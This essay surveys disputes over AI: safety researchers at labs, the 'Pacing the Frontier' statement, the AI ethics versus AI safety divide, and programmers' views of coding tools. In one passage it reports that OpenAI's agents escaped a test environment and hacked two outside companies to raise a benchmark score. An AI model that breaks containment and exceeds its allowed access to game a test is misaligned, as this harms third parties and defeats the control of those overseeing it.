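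In an open letter that *Transformer* published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked researchers at the labs to leave if they truly prioritise safety. He granted that they have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model out. He also wrote that for years he had believed catastrophic risks were remote because he needed to believe it to keep doing the work he loved. Bengio has a stake in the outcome, since he wants some of these researchers to join nonprofits like his own, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

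Staff at the labs know these arguments. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI lab depends largely on how much difference one more careful person makes there. If the lab could easily hire someone just as careful, a researcher who leaves does it little harm and can do useful work elsewhere. If careful people are the reason the lab holds back a bad model, it becomes more reckless when they leave, as in the example of the ten colleagues whose most cautious members left first. The answer may also depend on the job, because making models more capable speeds up the race in a way that looking for faults in them does not, though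 neither side has measured any of these effects.

Personal and financial interests make it harder to take either side's word. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and the head of its AI governance grants sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. His stake grew to more than $500 million, and he reportedly moved it to a nonprofit. These ties could bias the moderates in Anthropic's favour, but they could also result from the moderates' beliefs, since people tend to join and fund companies they already trust.

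### "Pacing the Frontier"

At the start of 2026, Amodei still distanced himself from people who wanted to stop building AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

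On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that AI might soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

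*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. None of the leaders of their companies had signed the 2025 statement. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and that they wanted to be able to slow down later.

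By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026), but they were still a small minority. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous even though their bosses had endorsed the statement.

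The signatories were an alliance, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their differing views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, hoped the labs would voluntarily design the mechanisms before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI said people had to slow a deadly race in order to survive. Another OpenAI employee reassured "my accelerationist followers" of continued support for eliminating death and disease, one of the clearest examples in these comments of signalling to one's own side.

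Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from the wing that wants to stop, went through the statement clause by clause. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once rather than begin by saying it could help create better commutes. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording but supported the one the organisers chose, because the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. The organisers softened the language to attract people outside the stricter wing, which counts against Tooby's theory that strange beliefs serve as badges.

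### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's turn

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon asked other staff to rethink their work. His post had more than 115 million views within a day. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up its value.

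Critics often suspect that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was sincere, because someone who didn't mean the warning would have had good reason to wait two months. But they don't show that he was right, and Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no documents, specific incidents or proposals.

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic supported the substance of his warning. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. People with much the same fear had therefore made opposite choices about where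 to work. Coxon thought many colleagues stayed out of fatalism. Bengio's letter quotes him as saying that they had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

A few days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He still thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying them to understand later dangers to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments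 then try to coordinate with China.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would help Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent when the company could offer them several times their salary. Benton has already moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example.

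Karpf says nobody can read the essay neutrally. People who think Amodei is the good guy see responsible leadership in it, while those who think he is a huckster see more huckstering. Distrust has a similar effect in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of honest researchers. Still, critics had grounds for caution. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but by then the company had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes.

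### How far apart the two wings are now

Opinions on the danger and the need to slow down moved closer together in 2026. Bengio wrote that Altman and Amodei had given speeches at the UN Security Council very similar to his own. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much to slow down, who should go first and whether good people should stay at the labs in the meantime.

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic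 is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 and repeated that the driver had to stop.

Part of this gap is a factual disagreement about how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the work will take many years and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If the lead and the work each last one year, the United States can slow down by itself without falling behind, but if the work takes ten years, it needs an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume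 as slowly as possible without losing to China. Because he would keep building under some conditions, he fits poorly into either of Tegmark's two camps.

Some AI safety advocates disagree about whether one lab should stop alone. The usual objection is that less careful rivals would overtake it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds with a conditional pause, in which a lab stops work on new capabilities, moves staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody follows. A lab with a six-month lead could stop for two months and still be ahead when it resumed, but a lab without a lead would be taking a bigger risk.

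Status still plays some part. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, senses that in her circle the "sophisticated and worldly position" is to be very concerned about over-regulation. She thinks under-regulation is the greater danger, because it could be catastrophic, while over-regulation would mostly cause delay. This is one person's impression, and people may worry about over-regulation because they have seen bad rules rather than because of status.

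### PauseAI and Stop AI

The activist groups at the edge of the movement disagree about what should happen after AI development stops. PauseAI wants a halt until people can build advanced AI safely. Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on human-level AI. Commenters on Tegmark's post disagreed about whether this difference matters yet, since both groups want to stop development first. One wrote that, at least as PauseAI saw it, the two groups were currently on the same team.

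They differ more visibly in tactics. Police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in November 2025 a public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena for their trial while he was on stage at a public event.

Later that year Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its co-founders. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner had thrown a punch during an argument about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared days after the expulsion. Fearing an attack on OpenAI, members warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

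Stop AI's members acted more as DeScioli and Kurzban would predict, by judging what a person had done or might do, whoever the person was. Loyalty to the camp would have led them to protect their founder from the group's main opponent. They also had a practical reason, because violence by a founder could have destroyed the group. One case can't separate the two motives, but it shows that a group can hold an extreme position and still enforce limits on its own side.

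### Hostility between similar groups

Freud used the term "the narcissism of small differences" for dislike between groups that outsiders can hardly tell apart. One explanation, from social identity theory, is that people want their group to be distinct as well as good, and a similar group threatens that distinctness more than a very different one does. In the 2000s, the psychologist Judith White and her colleagues studied what they called horizontal hostility, and found that vegans had a lower opinion of vegetarians, who are closer to the mainstream, than vegetarians had of vegans. The wider theory has weaker support. In 2004, Jolanda Jetten and colleagues pooled experiments and found no overall tendency for people to favour their own group more when the other group resembled it. The results depended on how researchers measured favouritism and on how strongly people identified with their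 group.

Some of the dispute over Anthropic fits the pattern seen among vegans, in which the stricter group attacks the more mainstream one. People who want to stop AI call Anthropic a hypocrite, a charge they could hardly make against a company that had never claimed to be careful. Amodei's attack on doomerism went in the opposite direction. He had a practical reason for it, since he blamed sensational warnings for a backlash, and outsiders don't always distinguish one kind of safety advocate from another.

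The critics' beliefs explain much of their criticism, even if they have no special dislike of people similar to them. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will worry most about whoever is closest to building it, and in September 2026 Karpf thought that was Anthropic. Critics may also put more effort into criticising a company that might listen. To separate these explanations, one could compare how often people in the stricter wing attack Anthropic with how often they attack an equally advanced lab that is less interested in safety. If similarity makes critics more hostile, they should attack Anthropic more often. Bengio's letter, at least, criticises Altman, Amodei and Hassabis together. Soares also thanked the people behind "Pacing the Frontier" for their work, and Lifland began his criticism of Amodei by commending him for publishing his views.

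## A split inside one research field: AI ethics and AI safety

In 2022 the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. A few months earlier he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. That November he told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to Monty Python's rival Judean liberation fronts. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the joke overly pointed but sadly not baseless.

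Both groups think that AI companies take too little care, and both want governments to regulate them. One would expect the two groups to be allies based on these shared interests alone.

### Gebru's exit from Google

The first rupture was between AI ethics researchers and their employer, Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team in 2020, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text, and write so fluently that people imagine a mind behind the words.

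Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. She set conditions and said that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December the company replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. The company fired Mitchell the following February, and she appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

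Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, DAIR's staff study the AI industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and the ideologies of people who want to build AGI.

The AI safety camp had no part in Gebru's exit, but the exit helps to explain later suspicions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the grievances of both groups. One is that companies punished people who raised present harms, and now invest in the concerns of AI safety or at least pay lip service to them. People who remembered 2020 could suspect that an AI company warning about extinction had chosen the risk that would disrupt its business least.

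### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The first source it cites for its claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity" is the Stochastic Parrots paper.

The paper's listed authors did not welcome the citation. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts and turned attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They named three harms that the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the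 concentration of power. They made the camp's usual demands for disclosure and accountability, and also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and immigrants at "digital border walls".

The word "ignored" was too strong, because the letter asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and it called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But the reply was right about the letter's main demand. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that a pause would not ban the use of systems already on the market, so six months without a bigger model would not have helped traumatised content moderators.

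One small exchange shows how little goodwill there was. In a footnote, the letter listed eugenics and human cloning as examples of technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had successfully paused. Gebru and colleagues objected, also in a footnote, that the letter had described the harm of eugenics as only potential when it was real.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Seven months later, perhaps in response to the criticism or to gain allies, the institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group, on "Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

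The word "imaginary" has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies. The incident was both a failure of control and a present harm.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Émile Torres then asked why anyone wants to build AGI. Their answer was a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which adds singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and longtermism to transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass humans fairly soon. Cosmists, like Extropians, hope that our descendants will spread through space in forms very different from ours. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

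DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru and Torres argue that researchers should stick to systems with defined tasks, which builders can test, because nobody can properly test a machine that is meant to do everything. In the more famous part of the paper, they trace the ambition to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that promises of utopia and threats of extinction both help to justify the project and to hide the people it hurts.

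Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* is the best-known reply and appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Despite its title, it concedes that the movements grouped under the label have things in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares this to how much a medieval peasant would think Republicans and Democrats have in common. The movements also share some history, going back to the Extropians' mailing list.

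Brennan objects that Torres treats shared premises as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space or become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity within 30 years will put that risk ahead of climate change whether or not they care about people in the far future, because everyone now alive would die too.

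This is mostly convincing. Gebru and Torres could answer that the alarming forecasts come from the same circles as the philosophy, so the philosophy may influence which forecasts people find plausible. But their theory doesn't explain Torres's own position well. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. The two hold opposed philosophies and still support similar policies, so a person's philosophy is a poor guide to the policy they support.

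The engineering argument does not depend on this history. Many people in AI safety would accept half of the argument, since they also say that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, but the label obscures this agreement. It also treats two mutually hostile camps as one opponent, so AI ethics researchers do not have to choose between them.

Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, treats AI ethicists in a similar way. He finds that they rarely explain why they consider existential risk negligible, judges their arguments weak when they do, and looks for psychological reasons why they keep dismissing the risk. He may be right about particular people, but someone who has decided that an opponent's view has a psychological cause has little reason to keep considering it.

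### Caricatures and real differences

Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes each group holds of the other, then debunk them. The stereotype of AI safety is an insular group of well-off white men from elite universities who worry about extinction because no smaller disaster would affect them. AI ethics researchers are stereotyped as people who sneer instead of arguing, dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect", and busy themselves with trivial problems while ignoring a looming catastrophe.

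The biggest real difference they find is over how likely it is that someone will build AI agents nobody can control. People in AI safety generally think this will eventually happen if the technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics think the chance of it in the foreseeable future is negligible. The disagreement also affects trust. People who keep warning about the risk will seem deluded or dishonest to those who think it is close to zero, and people who dismiss it will seem reckless to those who think it is large.

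The two camps also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and AI ethics as giving priority to people who are already the most burdened. Suppose a government can pay either to lower the chance of all eight billion people dying by one in a million, or to save 5,000 poor patients from faulty medical software. Someone who counts expected lives will choose the first, because it saves 8,000 on average. Someone who gives extra weight to the poor may choose the second, and so may someone who thinks the one-in-a-million figure is made up. An observer would find it hard to tell which of those two reasons led someone to choose the second.

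The two groups also disagree about how much choice developers have. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the race to build bigger systems is "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions driven by profit. People in AI safety more often describe a competition that no single company or country can leave.

Bristow and colleagues accept that talk of extinction helps companies. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and can steer lawmakers away from questions such as copyright. Some in AI ethics would like safety researchers to admit this. Safety researchers could do so with little harm to their argument, because whether a warning is true doesn't depend on who benefits from it.

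To reduce the hostility, Bristow and colleagues propose institutions with separate departments for each kind of risk, joint projects, experiments on disputed claims, and more democratic control of AI. They also ask people to be "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Doing so may be difficult. Bristow and colleagues themselves withheld some of their references to protect individuals, and because of "the sensitivity of the topic" they named none of the people who had helped them. If Tooby is right that people use beliefs to show loyalty to their group, surprising validators may also look disloyal.

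### What 83.1 per cent counts

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. The researchers classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classed authors the same way, based on all their papers combined.

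The main result is that 83.1 per cent of links stay inside a group, a measure called homophily. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on one side. But they also classed 51 per cent of the researchers in the network, which includes only people with at least two papers, as mixed. If half the researchers work on both sides, it is not obvious how so few links can cross between groups.

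Their other figures help to solve the puzzle: 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. These percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 links between the two groups.

| Link between | Number |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 277 |
| Two ethics authors | 214 |
| A safety author and an ethics author | 100 |
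| All links | 591 |

Links within the two groups make up 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, so the calculation can't include a third group of mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each to one side.

Excluding authors with papers on both sides would make homophily 100 per cent. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so someone with a pure safety record can never have written a paper with someone with a pure ethics record. Most likely, each mixed author counted towards the side their papers leaned to. If so, about five in six links join people who lean the same way, which is a much milder finding than five in six joining people who never work on the other side.

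Even the milder figure is probably too high, because every joint paper shifts the labels of all its authors in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller found far more homophily than in networks with randomly shuffled labels, but that comparison doesn't correct for this bias.

The keywords cause a different kind of error. In a test on papers labelled by hand, they had false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model screened out irrelevant papers, but the rest were still assigned to a side by keyword. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any study of fairness, and "AI transparency" should match both lists. Some of the mixed authors may therefore work on only one side.

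The study's second well-known claim is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The abstract refers to papers, but the results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random only lowers the figure to 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect most scientific networks, and this one would depend on them with or without a split.

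A fairer measure of the gap is the share of researcher pairs that a chain of five co-authorships can connect. Such a chain connects 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent if the field labels were assigned at random. But it connects only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

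The divide is therefore modest. The study also doesn't compare it with the gap between two neighbouring fields that get on well. Computer vision and speech researchers probably write few papers together, and nobody takes this as a sign of dislike.

### Ignoring each other

A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), comes closer to measuring hostility. It examined 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, including preprints from safety labs. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Of the papers the model could read in full, 95.4 per cent were "disengaged". Another 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 made substantive connections, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach.

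Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from mere absence. A paper on why robots fail in unfamiliar surroundings counts as disengaged if it never discusses AI ethics, even if it had no reason to. Most of the 95.4 per cent probably reflects ordinary specialisation, like that of Abbott's social scientists who happily ignore one another's methods. The scores are also less certain than they look, because the human and model scores agreed only moderately until the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

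Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. Two years earlier, Häggström had set out to describe a symmetrical feud, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Making fewer attacks doesn't make AI safety the friendlier field, because ethics researchers also complain, among other things, about being passed over. AI safety papers mention AI ethics more often than AI ethics papers mention AI safety, but usually only in passing.

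The two fields share more problems than is apparent from their papers. Researchers in both study why models give the answers they do, what benchmarks measure, and how to govern companies across borders. The fields engage with each other most often over human values. About three in ten bridging papers and a similar share of confrontational ones deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. Some researchers use safety methods to ask whose values a system should follow, while others deny that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into one target. None of the bridging or confrontational papers dealt with technical robustness, where there is less to disagree about.

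Researchers don't divide neatly into two camps. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers, social scientists and governance specialists gave similar severity ratings to four risks, including human extinction. Most participants came through a conference set up to bring the fields together, so the survey presumably underrepresents people who despise the other side.

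The survey shows that status influences researchers' choice of methods. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines and valued studies of human subjects less than social scientists did. One theoretical researcher avoided such studies because she feared colleagues would think she was "doing 'woman' research".

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If talk of extinction does crowd out everything else, ethics researchers have good reason to resent it.

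Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk reduce public concern about AI's present harms. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. They then rated which outcomes AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

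The frightening headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

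The study answers the claim about ordinary readers fairly well, at least for a single exposure to headlines. Hoes called the distant threat "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study online. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but calls that phrase "beyond obnoxious".

Ratings can't show whether the claim about money is true, because a person can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a foundation can spend each dollar only once and a senator can invite only so many witnesses. Häggström describes two possibilities. Suppose funders split 100 million dollars between the two fields, with 30 million for safety and 70 million for ethics. If safety's share rises to half and the total stays the same, ethics falls to 50 million. If public alarm also raises the total to 160 million, ethics gets 80 million, more than before.

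The limited evidence favours the second possibility. Häggström cites a review by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after the pause letter and that year's statement on extinction. But ChatGPT had just made everything about AI more newsworthy, so ethics might have gained even more without the letter and statement. Häggström also cites a small experiment by Friedrich, in which people who first thought about AI safety became more supportive of action on ethical problems.

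Whether AI ethics and AI safety compete may depend on the resource. A donor who gives to AI safety for fear of extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics, in which case AI ethics loses nothing. Places on expert panels and technology reporters' time are closer to fixed, so the two fields are more likely to compete for them. Nobody seems to have traced individual grants or hearings to see what each field won at the other's expense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis but suspect it may be a main cause of the confrontation.

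If they are right, that would help explain why the attacks come mostly from AI ethics. Researchers who believe their field is losing a competition have more reason to complain about it than researchers in the field that is winning. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" even at a conference founded to unite the two fields.

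## A split inside one profession: programmers and AI coding tools

Programmers who argue about AI coding tools disagree about whether a machine should write their code, and seldom about extinction or regulation. They can try these tools themselves, unlike a forecast about superintelligence, so if they disagreed only about how well the tools work, the argument should fade as more of them tried one.

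### A sceptic changes his mind

In January 2026 the programmer Nolan Lawson described in *AI tribalism* how he had changed sides. A year earlier he had thought large language models were amusing toys, unfit for real software. By the time he wrote the piece, Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and edits programs on instruction, was producing about 90 per cent of his code.

He gives several reasons for his early scepticism. The first people to praise the tools were "crypto bros" who had just been selling NFTs of monkeys, and whose opinions on programming he respected least. His managers seemed to be telling him to learn the tools so that they could replace him. The best engineers he knew had tried them briefly and were unimpressed. He could also type faster than the autocomplete, with fewer mistakes.

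Only the first of these reasons is dislike of an out-group. The second is worry about Lawson's job, and the third is evidence. He still found many of the promoters "smug and boorish" after he changed his mind, so his dislike was not enough to keep him a sceptic once the tools got better. As with Yudkowsky's reversal on the singularity, dislike of the people on the other side probably delayed a change that had other causes.

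Some readers thought tribalism did not fully explain the divide. One of them, Mike K., had been both enthusiastic and terrified for years because of what he had seen the tools do, and he dismissed "the LinkedIn weirdo crowd". He assumed that sceptics were also judging from experience, and guessed that programmers who plan from the top down get more out of the tools than those who build up from small pieces. Lawson thought this plausible because he had a colleague who loved autocomplete but never took to Claude Code, the reverse of his own experience.

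Other readers had objections that experience would not settle. One, edsu, wrote that professional developers should think about the social and political effects of technical decisions, and that calling this tribalism was "a bit dismissive". Bruno A said that AI companies had built the tools on stolen work. Lawson replied that the companies had used his work too, but he had published most of it under a permissive licence and had never minded. Bruno A answered that Lawson shouldn't assume everyone else felt the same.

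Tim McCormack called himself an "AI hater" and refused on principle to use AI coding tools until he had no other choice. Yet he acknowledged, as Lawson did, that some people find them useful.

### Craft, results and broken code

In *Grief and the AI Split*, the web developer Les Orchard argues that AI coding tools exposed an existing difference between programmers. Some love the craft of writing code, while others mainly want to make the computer do something. When everyone wrote code by hand, both groups used the same editors and shipped the same products, so nobody could tell them apart. Now programmers can let a machine write the code or insist on writing it themselves, and their choice reveals why they took up the work. Orchard counts himself among those who mainly want results. He learned BASIC at seven because he wanted to make things happen on the screen, not because he found it beautiful.

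Orchard thinks the two groups also grieve over different things. Craft-lovers miss the work itself, and he quotes another essay by Lawson, "We Mourn Our Craft", on the pleasure of moulding code like clay. Orchard himself worries about the open web and his career. He finds these losses easier to act on, because a person can learn new tools or push for a better web.

This is an explanation based on identity, but unlike Tajfel's schoolboys, Orchard's programmers didn't know there were two groups.

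Lawson fits the theory poorly. He mourns the craft more eloquently than anyone Orchard quotes, yet he has handed nine-tenths of it to AI. A love of craft may explain how programmers feel about the tools better than it explains whether they use them, especially when employers influence that choice. Orchard also relies on his own impressions. Programmers who have stopped writing code have a reason to remember never having cared much about it, so a fair test would have to draw on what programmers said about their motives before the tools arrived.

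There is better evidence that experience matters. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reports on a survey he ran last winter of more than 300 developers, most of whom said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. One senior engineer wrote to Newport in January that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Months later, the engineer wrote again to say that features he had made with it had crashed his company's product twice, his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again, and he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

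The comments on Newport's article suggest that how well the tool works depends a lot on the project. A developer of reinsurance software had loved it for a new project, but on the old, tangled code at work its biggest change fixed one case and broke all the others. Several people building software from scratch reported no unusual trouble. Another engineer got an AI-written bug fix through a strict review and then could barely explain it to a manager. The comments show that two competent programmers can use the same tool and honestly reach opposite conclusions, but they don't show how common each experience is, because people who comment tend to have a story to tell.

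### What programmers tell surveys

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, found much less division than the essays might suggest. Among those who answered the question about attitudes to using AI tools at work, 62 per cent were favourable, 15 per cent were neutral and just over a fifth were unfavourable. Only 7 per cent were very unfavourable.

The answers about trust are even less polarised. While 7 per cent trusted AI with many tasks, including important decisions, and 12 per cent didn't trust it for most tasks, about 80 per cent fell in between: 48 per cent trusted the output when they could easily check it, 16 per cent trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and another 16 per cent trusted it only for low-risk work. Stack Overflow says 87 per cent now have some trust in AI, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but the 87 per cent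 includes those who trust it only for low-risk work.

The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Most of them are selective about where they use them. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Daily users like AI more than developers as a whole do (71 against 62 per cent), though this may be because people who like a tool use it more.

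Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents are volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. People devoted to chatbots may no longer visit the site, and people who detest AI may be especially keen to answer.

### What open-source projects allow

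Open-source software projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which maintainers review and accept or reject. AI has made it easy to produce changes that look plausible but don't work, so maintainers have had to decide what to allow.

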